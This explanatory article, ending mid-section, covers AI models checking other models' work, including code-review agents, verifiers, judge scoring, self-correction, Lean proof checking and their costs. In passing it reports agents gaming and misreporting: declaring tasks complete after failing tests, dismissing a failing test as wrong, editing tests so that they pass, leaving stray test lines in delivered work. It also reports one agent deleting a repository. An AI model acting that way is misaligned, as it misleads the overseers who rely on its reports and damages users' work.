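# AI models checking AI work in place of people: cost, latency and oversight

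## What does it mean for a model to check a model's work?

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, now write computer code, mathematical proofs and long reports faster than people can read them. Models now do much of the reading too. After one model produces the work, another model, or sometimes the same one, looks for faults and either accepts the work or sends it back. (In computer science, "model checking" also refers to an older, different method of proving that a hardware or software design behaves as specified.) The practice has gone furthest in software, where a single bug fix can illustrate most of its parts.

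### A bug fix from report to merge

Suppose a user reports that the export button in an application does nothing. In a conventional team, an engineer reproduces the fault, finds the cause, changes the code and opens a *pull request*, which is a proposed change to the shared code that colleagues review before merging it. A second engineer then reads the changed lines, perhaps starts the application and presses the button, asks for a missing test, and approves the change.

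One team at OpenAI has given nearly all of that to a model. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) lists what the company's coding system, Codex, can do there from a single prompt. It reproduces the reported bug, records a video of the failure, writes a fix, operates the application to confirm that the fix works, and records a second video. Then it opens the pull request, responds to comments from people and other AI reviewers, repairs failed builds and merges the change. It passes the case to a person, which is called *escalation*, "only when judgment is required". People on the team may review pull requests but need not, and they spend their time choosing what to build and turning user feedback into acceptance criteria. Lopopolo cautions that this depends heavily on tooling the team built for one code base, and that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment.

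The *author model* is the model that writes the fix. A *checker* is a model that judges work a model has produced; other names for it in papers and products are verifier, critic, judge and reviewer. Codex works here as an *agent*, meaning that it does the task in many steps, running commands and editing files, and uses the result of each step in the next. Some of its runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep, so a checker may have to judge many small decisions where it once judged a single answer.

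An agent runs inside software, called a *harness*, that supplies its tools and instructions and decides when it is finished. *VeriHarness* (2026) builds its checker from the same model that did the work, by running that model in a second harness with its own tools and checking procedure. *Veritas* (2026) compares checkers that all run the same model in different standard harnesses, and their quality scores on τ²-bench ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. A claim that a model is a good checker is therefore incomplete unless it names the harness.

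In a *self-check*, a model checks its own work in the same session that produced it. In an *independent review*, a separate session that did not produce the work checks it, using either the same model or another one. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why the difference matters. An agent had to reproduce in Python a program written in COBOL, an old business programming language. It tested its version on valid and invalid transactions, and every test passed. A second model then received the task and access to the agent's workspace, without permission to change the work, and tried a calculation with a negative result. The Python program wrote a minus sign that the COBOL original would have left out, and the extra character broke the required record format. The agent reproduced the discrepancy, repaired it and passed the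 benchmark's grader. In the run without a reviewer, the agent declared success based on its own comparisons, but failed the grader.

A *checking round* is one cycle of check, findings and repair, and it can end before the repair is finished. In another task from Zhang and colleagues, the reviewer correctly found that a program did not finish its cleanup after a cancellation, but the run hit its 45-minute limit before the agent had completed a repair, so the final work still contained the fault.

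Providers charge by the *token*, a word or a fragment of one. At the rates Zhang and colleagues used, the author model in the COBOL case cost $1.79 per million tokens of fresh input and $5.37 per million tokens of output. The model that reviewed its work cost $0.30 for input and $1.19 for output.

### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A *false pass* is faulty work that the checker accepts. A *false alarm* is sound work, or a sound part of it, that the checker reports as faulty. Imagine 100 pieces of work, 20 of them faulty, and a checker that sorts them like this:

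| | Checker reports a fault | Checker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty work | 15 | 5 (false passes) | 20 |
| Sound work | 10 (false alarms) | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of reported faults that are real, here 15 of 25, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the checker reports, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The table counts each piece of work once. When a piece can have several faults, precision and recall are calculated by counting faults instead of pieces.

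Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a checker. Suppose a checker reviews 100 pieces of work, 20 of them faulty, and judges 85 correctly. A checker that accepted everything unread would be right about 80. The rate of false passes also depends on how it is calculated. If the first checker accepts 75 pieces, including 5 faulty ones, it has passed 25% of the faulty work, but only about 7% of the work it accepted is faulty. The 7% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to rely on accepted work, and the 25% figure is the relevant one for comparing two checkers on the same work.

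False alarms are also easier to discover than false passes. If a checker reports a fault, a person or the author model can test the input in question to see whether the fault is real. An acceptance doesn't identify an input to test, so a false pass tends to stay hidden until the work fails in use or someone checks it again.

### When checking is easier than producing

A model can catch mistakes made by a model of the same ability partly because checking is often easier than doing the work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidate numbers against the rules but checking a filled grid is trivial. The same can be true of software when a good test exists. If a test of the export button failed before the fix and passes after it, people can tell that the button now works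 in the case tested without understanding the fix. Someone has to write the test first, which Wei treats as up-front effort that makes each later attempt quick to check.

A test covers only the cases in it, though, and the COBOL agent's own tests all passed. Without good tests, a checker has to read the code, and checking loses some of its advantage over writing. Wei mentions data-processing programs where understanding someone else's code takes as long as writing your own.

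Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, says that a gibberish book summary is easy to spot, but judging a coherent one may require reading the book, which Huyen estimates takes a person hours and a model seconds. Similarly, given a forty-page report with 200 citations, a checker that reads only the report can catch contradictions and sums that do not add up. To confirm that every citation supports its sentence, it must open all 200 sources. A model's speed lets it make checks that people would skip. But a model can also give a verdict without doing the reading, and the verdict alone will not show whether it did.

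### From school mathematics to code review

Researchers trained models to check other models' work some years before coding agents came into wide use. At OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. On new problems, the first model again wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one to submit. This improved results about as much as making the first model 30 times larger. However, some solutions reached the right answer by bad reasoning and were still marked right. Small verifiers also did well on the work of much larger models, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the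 verifiers often relied on coarse rules of thumb. When the verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from, results got worse, apparently because the larger pool held more wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

Chatbot answers were harder to check because open questions have no answer key. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked GPT-4, a leading model of the time, which of two answers was better. Ties aside, it agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (81%). In a small test on ten mathematics questions, however, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 when it first worked out its own answer and then used that as a reference. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied written criticism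 instead, to help the people whose ratings train ChatGPT. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model, CriticGPT, to point bugs out. It caught more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques tended to include more real bugs and more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

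### How common the practice is now

By 2026, AI checkers are common in software teams, mostly alongside human reviewers. At OpenAI, Codex reviews every internal pull request. For its *AI Code Review Report 2026*, the engineering publication LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026) reports the main results in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*. Of the respondents, 47% say their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, but the wording doesn't specify whether the review is a self-check or happens in a fresh session. Meanwhile, 82% say that developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it, and 74% say that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

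It is less clear how closely those people read. Some 58% of respondents say they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in software delivery according to 45%, a result that favours the sponsor's commercial interests. Since adopting AI, 38% have seen review cycles slow down and 25% have seen them speed up. The survey also asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. In response, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

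A small sample of public projects points to less human review than the survey does. Amplifying, which publishes statistics on coding agents, examined 268 merged pull requests by agents on the code-hosting site GitHub in the summer of 2026. It found no human reviewer for 54.5% of them. Some of these may have had no reviewer of any kind, so a model did not necessarily review them all in a person's place.

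### Money, time, errors and attention

Having a model check work instead of a person changes how much money is spent, how long the work takes to be ready, how many errors get through, and how much human attention is needed. Improving one often worsens another. Huyen points out that using the same model to write and to judge roughly doubles the bill, and that placing a judge between the model and its user makes the user wait. A second round of checking may catch more faults, but it adds to the cost and usually to the wait. Lopopolo's team was short of human time and attention. It keeps few checks that can hold up a merge, reasoning that with agents this fast, delays do more harm than mistakes, which are easy to correct. In the LeadDev survey, as Kerner reports, only 22% of respondents say their organizations track the defects that reach production.

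A person would need 83 hours to check the same 100 pieces of work at fifty minutes each, the pace of the contractors whom McAleese and colleagues hired. If people check only the 25 pieces that the checker reports, they need 21 hours and spend about 8 of them on sound work, and 5 faulty pieces go out without a person reading them. But a person who read all 100 would miss some faults too. The contractors missed more of the planted bugs than the models did, so the 5 false passes should be compared with the number that person would have missed.

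## How does a checker reach a verdict on a long task?

How many faults a checker misses depends largely on what it does before giving a verdict. It may only read the work, in which case the verdict rests entirely on the model's judgment, or it may also open the files behind the work and run tests. The model's judgment hardly matters when a proof-checking program determines the verdict.

### Reading against a rubric

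The simplest checker is a model with a prompt. It receives the task, the finished work, a *rubric* (a written list of what good work must satisfy) and often the *trajectory* (the log of every step the agent took). For the export button, a rubric might require that the exported file contain every row on the screen and that the other buttons still work. The checker then writes an assessment and gives a score. At Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, a separate grader with a rubric raised success at generating structured files by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems (Osmani, 2026, *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*).

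The verdict depends partly on how the rubric is worded. "Is this work correct?" combines several questions, and a checker may answer whichever one stands out in the log. For coding agents, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) split it into three in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*: whether the work meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. They showed a model pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. The model scored the successful attempt higher in 75% to 76% of pairs when it used any one criterion, and in 78.3% when the scores from all three were averaged.

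A checker that only reads the log can detect that the agent skipped a test, but it can't determine what the test would have shown. Much of the log is also the agent's own account of what it did.

### Scoring several attempts and choosing the best

Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. Kwok and colleagues pick the best of an agent's attempts at a task, but they use an ordinary model without further training. Their main change is how they read the model's score.

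A language model produces text by giving a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a judge model scores attempts from 1 to 5. It puts 60% on "4" and 40% on "5" for attempt A, and 70% on "4" and 30% on "3" for attempt B. An ordinary judge reports the most likely score, so both attempts get a 4 and tie. Averaging over the probabilities gives A a 4.4 and B a 3.7. Ordinary scores tied in about 27% of the comparisons that Kwok and colleagues made, and the averaged scores never tied.

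The full score of an attempt averages over criteria and repeated readings as well:

R = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g)

Here C is the number of criteria, K is the number of times the model repeats each reading, and g runs over the levels of the scale. The term p(v_g) is the probability the model gives to level g in that reading, and φ(v_g) is that level's numerical value. The main experiments used 3 criteria, 8 repetitions and 20 levels. Going from the coarsest scale to 20 levels raised accuracy on pairs from 73.1% to 77.5%. Going from one reading to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%, with most of the gain coming from the first few readings. Repetition averages out random variation, but it doesn't remove a mistake the model makes on every reading.

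The next step is to rank the attempts. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, the method turns each pair into a probability that A is better than B:

P(A better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

A lead of 0.3 gives A about 0.57 of a win and B the other 0.43. Because 20 attempts make 190 pairs, the method avoids comparing them all. It first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares only neighbours. Each attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels any bias the model has toward either position. The few attempts that do best become *pivots*. The method then compares every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with each other, and submits the attempt with the highest average share of wins. In a trial with 20 attempts per task, an attempt picked at random succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing all pairs raised this to 67.4%, and using nine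 pivots raised it to 67.1% with about a quarter fewer comparisons.

In one task from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In one attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. In another, it gave up on the original query, added indexes to a copy of the database and used the copy's output as its reference. The agent reported matching outputs both times, but the second attempt failed the benchmark's hidden test. In its written reasoning, the checker reliably identified the unsound comparison, but described it so mildly that a judge scoring from 1 to 5 gave the attempts equal scores in 88 of 100 trials. The judge preferred the right attempt in the other 12. The averaged 20-level score preferred the right attempt in 77 trials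 and the wrong one in 23. Breaking the judge's ties by coin toss would have given about 56 right answers, so the 20-level score is better, but it also turns some ties into wrong choices.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of tasks in the full Terminal-Bench V2 on a single attempt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and lighter Google model, checked five attempts per task and chose one, the success rate was 86.5%. A perfect checker would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini obtained a little over a third of the available gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, Gemini chose among three attempts, each from a different model. The chosen attempts solved 78.2% of the issues, while the three models averaged 76.1%. The best of the three solved 76.8%, so the checker added only 1.4 points over using that model alone.

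The method needs the probabilities behind the score, which outside users cannot get from some leading models. To work around this with GPT-5.5, Kwok and colleagues had it write an assessment, which Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored. This ranked pairs correctly 80.1% of the time on a single reading, compared with 74.9% when GPT-5.5 gave the score itself.

### Checking a report claim by claim

A long report can be right on forty points and wrong on two, and a single score doesn't show which two are wrong. *VeriHarness* breaks the work into claims and checks them against the source files. A claim can be a figure, a reading of a contract clause, or a statement that a required section is present. The checker never sees a reference answer or the benchmark's grading rubric.

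The checker starts with ten attempts at the same task. In a simplified example with three attempts, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue according to its final financial report. Two attempts use a draft and give 100 million. The third uses the final report and gives 120 million. All three label the figure as US dollars.

One session of the model, the *disagreement resolver*, looks for points where the attempts differ and chooses checks that would distinguish between the candidate answers. Here it opens the version history, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and rules out 100 million. A second session, the *consensus challenger*, separately examines the points where all the attempts agree. It recalculates shared figures, re-examines shared interpretations of the task, and searches for requirements that every attempt missed. It finds that the source gives revenue in euros.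 A third session reads both sets of findings, picks the attempt with the fewest important defects, and writes a plan for correcting it. The delivered report gives €120 million, with a record that links each claim to the check and the evidence. Claims that the evidence can't settle stay marked as open.

Agreement among repeated attempts is an unreliable sign that an answer is right. Claude Opus 4.8 made ten attempts at each task in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, law and consulting work. Of 917 claims on which all ten attempts agreed, 34% were wrong. Of 775 claims on which the attempts disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in only 47%. A majority vote would therefore discard many correct answers that the agent had found.

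The scores below are for Claude Opus 4.8 as both author model and checker, each on its benchmark's own scale.

| Benchmark | Work the agent delivers | Single attempt | Chosen attempt | Chosen and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Memos, financial models, answers | 35.8 | 41.2 | 47.5 |
| Workspace-Bench Lite | Documents and other files | 60.5 | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| WorkBuddy Bench | Code changes and office files | 79.0 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
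| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Business workbooks | 30.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 |
| JobBench | Files for 35 office occupations | 42.8 | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| Average | | 49.6 | 53.7 | 56.1 |

With Gemini 3.5 Flash in both roles, choosing among attempts raised the average from 47.2 to 51.6, and repair raised it to 53.4. On the same attempts, the scoring method of Kwok and colleagues reached 49.5 with Flash and 51.2 with Opus. The VeriHarness developers ran this test themselves, using four readings per comparison where Kwok and colleagues had used eight.

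Access to the files explains only part of the gain. A checker with the same files and tools, but without the division of labour or the written guidance, achieved about half the gain. The guidance consists of 18 *skills*, short instructions on how particular kinds of work go wrong. One is an instruction to test whether a growth rate covers the years in its label. With Opus, removing the skills lowered the average score after repair from 56.1 to 53.8. The model also wrote its own skills, starting with none and learning from graded failures. These raised scores on new APEX-Agents tasks by 11 points, more than the skills written by people did.

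### Running tests

VeriHarness has to investigate each new report from scratch. In software, a check can be a test, a small program that runs the code and shows whether it behaved as required. Osmani recommends three kinds of test for work by agents.

An *end-to-end test* goes through the application as a user would. In an online shop, it registers a customer, puts an item in the cart, pays and waits for the confirmation page. If the payment form doesn't load, the test stops there and can save a screenshot of the disabled order button. A *unit test* checks one small piece of code and is faster, but every piece can pass while the checkout is broken.

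A *property test* checks a rule that should hold for every input, using a testing library that generates thousands of inputs that might break it. For a program that compresses files, the rule could be that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. The library picks the inputs, so they do not depend on what the author model thought might go wrong, but the rule can still be wrong. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that inferred such rules from existing code and tested them. The agent found real bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three widely used Python packages, but the team validated the findings extensively by hand before reporting them.

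A *differential test* gives the same inputs to an old system and its replacement and compares the results. It would suit the COBOL rewrite, where the agent's own comparisons missed a negative result. Osmani advises using random inputs or a sample of real traffic, which would be more likely to include such a case. The team also needs a list of intended differences, or the test will report every improvement as a fault.

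Repeating a test uses few tokens because the model writes it once, an ordinary processor runs it, and the model reads only the results. Suppose a test takes 2,000 tokens to write and each result takes 20 to read. Two hundred runs would use 6,000 tokens, while rereading 5,000 tokens of code 200 times would use a million. Running the test still takes machine time, and agents run slow tests less often, after larger batches of changes, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find.

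An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends saving a test that fails because of the bug before asking for the fix, and having the harness block edits to test files while the agent works. If a test sometimes fails for no reason, agents learn to rerun it instead of fixing the code.

### Training a model to check proofs

A mathematical proof in ordinary language can't be run like code, so a checker has to read the argument. Marking only the final answer lets bad reasoning through, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues, and many problems have no final answer to mark because they ask only for a proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to read and check proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to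 score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0.

During training, the checker criticized each proof and scored it. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematicians' score. A checker could therefore receive the full reward for giving a bad proof the right score, even if the faults it listed did not exist.

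Shao and colleagues trained a second checker to rate the first one's criticisms. Mathematicians scored how accurate and well justified the criticisms were, and the second checker learned to predict those scores. The researchers then multiplied the first checker's reward by the second's rating, so invented faults lowered the reward. The average rating of the first checker's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the second checker produced these ratings, so they show improvement only by the standard the first was trained on.

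With both checkers, the team could label new proofs without people. The first checker examined each proof many times, and the second voted on whether the reported faults were real. If enough of the reviews giving the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no reported fault held up, it got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling.

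The author model needed training in judging its own work, since it tended to rate its proofs correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made it grade each proof it wrote, and based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the grading. A worthless proof could still earn a reward of 0.24 if the model graded it accurately, but a wrong proof presented as perfect earned nothing.

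For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It used the criticisms to revise the proofs, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians who graded the results found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, the model scored 118 of 120 points, while the top human score was 90.

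### What a formal proof check establishes

Passing 64 readings is strong evidence, but each reading is still a model's opinion. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs without relying on opinion. The proofs are written in a formal language, where every step must follow from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. In Lean, the most prominent proof assistant in recent AI mathematics, a small core program called the *kernel* does the final check. The kernel checks the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how a model found it or whether the tools that helped had bugs.

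Checking a proof in Lean can be a large improvement over reading it. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind graded 200 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found 6.5% "meaningfully correct". The LeanMarathon system turned two research papers on such problems into complete Lean proofs of seven theorems. The proof for one of the papers is 8,513 lines long, but nobody has to read them to know that the steps are valid. People no longer need to write such code either. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), notes that Anthropic's full formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir".

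A file that Lean accepts can still contain gaps. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" or add their own axiom, and a theorem that relies on either can still appear as proved. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends listing every axiom that a proof uses. It puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to deceive, and for high-stakes cases of that kind it describes a tool called *comparator*. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and the tool builds the proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. Users must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the tool and the person who wrote the statement.

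The statement is the weakest of these. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, gives a small example. The intended theorem is that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but a faulty version says that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. No prime equals 4, so the conditions contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Lean accepts the proof because it is valid, but the theorem, named "primes_are_odd", establishes nothing about primes.

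Experts also make such mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 formal statements by Google DeepMind and others, has corrected 291 that did not express what the mathematicians meant. In at least 83% of those cases, the original wording was accurate and the error arose in translation. In others, the source was at fault. For example, attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 showed that the published question lacked several necessary conditions. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every addition. Automated provers also help, because when one quickly settles a supposedly open problem, the statement is usually faulty.

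It is safer if the statement exists before the proof. When OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, the formal version used a statement already in that collection, with only technical adaptations. Others had therefore written and reviewed the statement without knowing what the proof would need.

### Choosing an attempt or repairing one

A verdict can be used to pick one of several attempts or to improve a single one. To pick one, a checker only has to rank the attempts, without identifying what is wrong with any of them, but to guide a repair it must locate the fault precisely enough for a model to correct it.

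Choosing among attempts can't produce a better answer than the best attempt. In the revenue example, a majority vote gives $100 million and a perfect choice gives $120 million. Only an edit can produce €120 million, because no attempt had the right currency. This is why repair added 6.3 points to choosing on APEX-Agents with Opus, though it added only 0.7 on WorkBuddy Bench. The edits have to rest on evidence. When Opus wrote a new version from all ten attempts without consulting the files, it averaged 52.3, below the 53.7 that *VeriHarness* reached by choosing alone.

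A checker that chooses among attempts also always picks one, even when every attempt is faulty. On Terminal-Bench V2, all five attempts failed on 7.9% of the tasks, and the checker still ranked one attempt first. To know whether the work is fit to use, a team needs a separate decision to accept or reject it.

False alarms do more harm when a checker asks for corrections than when it chooses among several attempts. A checker that wrongly marks down one of ten attempts may still choose another that is just as good. But if it asks the author model to fix a fault that isn't there, the model may rewrite a sound passage and introduce a real error.

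## Should the author model or a separate model do the checking?

In 2023, models tended to become less accurate when they checked their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review, without outside information such as a test result. On school mathematics problems collected by Cobbe and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

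Other researchers had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to the experiments' design. In some experiments, the researchers stopped the revisions as soon as the answer matched the known solution, so a right answer could never become wrong. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. In another experiment, the review prompt explained the task better than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full explanation in the original prompt, first attempts at a writing task scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

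A coding agent today can run its program and read the error message, outside information that those models lacked. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works when a model has reliable feedback of this sort or has had large-scale training in self-correction.

Training also affects how well a model corrects its own mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own half-finished answer. A model that recovered from 80% of the mistakes in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own text would have a "blind spot" of 65%, or 1 − 28/80. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. These models could recognize the mistakes but usually carried on from them. Tsui found a likely cause in their training examples, which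 rarely contained corrections. The typical example had no word such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two datasets written by reasoning models had 30 and 170. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. However, tests with planted mistakes exaggerate the benefit of presenting a model's work as someone else's. When Tsui did this with errors the models had made themselves, they caught only 4% to 11%.

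Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, now do much of this checking unprompted. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check". These appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The researchers also measured how much a checker helps by subtracting the share of right answers among all answers from the share among those the checker accepts. The difference was close to zero when Qwen3 and DeepSeek models checked their own answers. It was larger when they checked other families of models, partly because checkers tend to accept mistakes that resemble their own. Training can still improve a model's checks on its own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*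 (2026), models trained to verify their solutions became better at catching errors while they worked and needed fewer tokens per problem. But a separate request for a self-check may add little if the model has already done one.

### Four points at which to check an agent's work

Those experiments used single questions. Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for agents that work through many steps. They studied many tasks, including the COBOL conversion, and tested 17 designs, grouped by when the harness intervenes.

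*Initial instructions* (two designs) come with the task and tell the agent to run what it builds as a user would, because rereading the code without spotting a fault is no evidence that it works. *Reminders* (three designs) arrive after the agent edits a file and tell it to run the changed part before continuing. *Completion gates* (eight designs) act when the agent tries to finish. The harness keeps the session open and prompts the agent to review its changes or run them. The harshest version tells the agent that an automated check found the task incomplete, although no check has run. In all these designs, the author model checks its own work. In *independent review* (four designs), a separate model in a fresh session runs its own tests on the agent's files and sends any objections back for repair.

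Seven coding models from Chinese developers served as author models, and one inexpensive model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, did all the independent reviews. The author models attempted each of a selection of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified tasks three times. Without any added check, they solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks on average. Zhang and colleagues also wrote VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as building a playable game or a spreadsheet. Raters compared the results with and without a given check side by side, without knowing which was which. Net preference is the share of comparisons that the checked version won, minus the share it lost.

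The table gives average gains in percentage points. Cost is the total for the author model, the checker and the repairs, as a multiple of the cost without an added check.

| Point of intervention | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench gain | Cost | VisualBench net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× | −3.2 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× | −3.2 |
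| Gate: early request to recheck | +4.8 | 1.13× | +4.1 | 1.20× | +2.7 |
| Gate: work rejected | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× | not tested |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× | +13.2 to +23.8 |

An "early" gate also opens once 80% of the time limit has passed, which leaves time for repairs. The four gate designs not shown in the table gained 0.7 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and almost nothing on SWE-bench.

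Independent review has the best results overall, but on SWE-bench its advantage is mainly lower cost. The best gate gained 6.2 points there and the best review gained 6.6, a difference too small to show which is better. However, the gate raised the cost by about half, while the review raised it by at most 4%. Gates that reject the work are expensive because the author model, usually the more expensive of the two, has to keep working. On Terminal-Bench, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps after a rejection, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to look over their changes.

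Reminders to test cost much less. In the Terminal-Bench runs without added checks, agents ran a recognizable check after only 6% to 14% of their edits before editing again or ending the run. With reminders, average output fell by 14% to 25% and accuracy rose. But a reminded agent may still test the wrong thing. In one task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to make the lines of a document fit the page by swapping words for synonyms from a given list. After a reminder, it confirmed that the document compiled without warnings but missed that some of its substitutions were not on the list.

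The VisualBench results depend heavily on one author model, Qwen3.8-Max, which had net preferences of 71 to 92 points with independent review. Excluding that model lowers the averages for the four review designs from 13–24 points to 4–13 points. All four averages remain positive, but most teams will probably see an effect closer to the lower range.

### Two repairs and one piece of damage

One Terminal-Bench task requires a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds dates in log lines that also contain an internet address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only if the address came before the date. In the run without an added check, one test line failed, and the model treated the test as wrong. It later tried 39 test lines of its own, all of which passed, and reported the task complete. The grader then rejected the pattern.

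In the reviewed run, the checker tested the pattern on a line it had written, "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and the pattern did not match anything in it. The checker reported that the work met seven of eight requirements and explained that the date came before the address. The agent's first repair failed on the same line. About ten turns later, the agent had a working version, which the grader passed.

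In a different run, the same model, MiniMax-M2.5, found the same fault itself after the harness's completion gate rejected its work. It ran 26 more tests without a failure, then tried a line with the date first and saw the problem. The rejection gave no hint of where to look. The checker, by contrast, supplied a failing example that the agent could rerun after each attempted repair.

The checker was equally specific when it objected to the stray minus sign in the COBOL conversion. It cited a short transaction record for which the two programs wrote files of different lengths, 103 bytes and 102. Before changing anything, the agent ran that record through the COBOL original. It then rewrote the Python arithmetic and repeated the comparison until the accounts, books and transactions files all matched.

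Rechecking can also ruin finished work. Another task requires a server that publishes two branches of a code repository as web pages, each with a fixed text. Kimi-K2.7-Code had built and tested the server when a completion gate required it to run everything once more as a user would. The model wrote another test, which added lines to both pages, and reported success without removing them, so the grader failed it. In the run without the gate, the same model restored the required text before finishing and passed. Qwen3.7-Max had been told at the start to test its work, and it failed the same task. It deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also deleted the script that published the pages.

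Independent review limits this risk, because the checker is not allowed to change the work and can write temporary tests only in a separate folder. But the author model still makes the repair, and in the standard design the harness accepts the repaired version without another review, so it could also accept a repair that breaks something else.

### What to show the checker

In all four review designs, the checker lists the task's requirements, gives each a weight from 1 to 3, and tests them one by one. A requirement counts as met only if the checker has run a test that shows it is met. If the checker can't run the decisive test, it must report the requirement as unverified.

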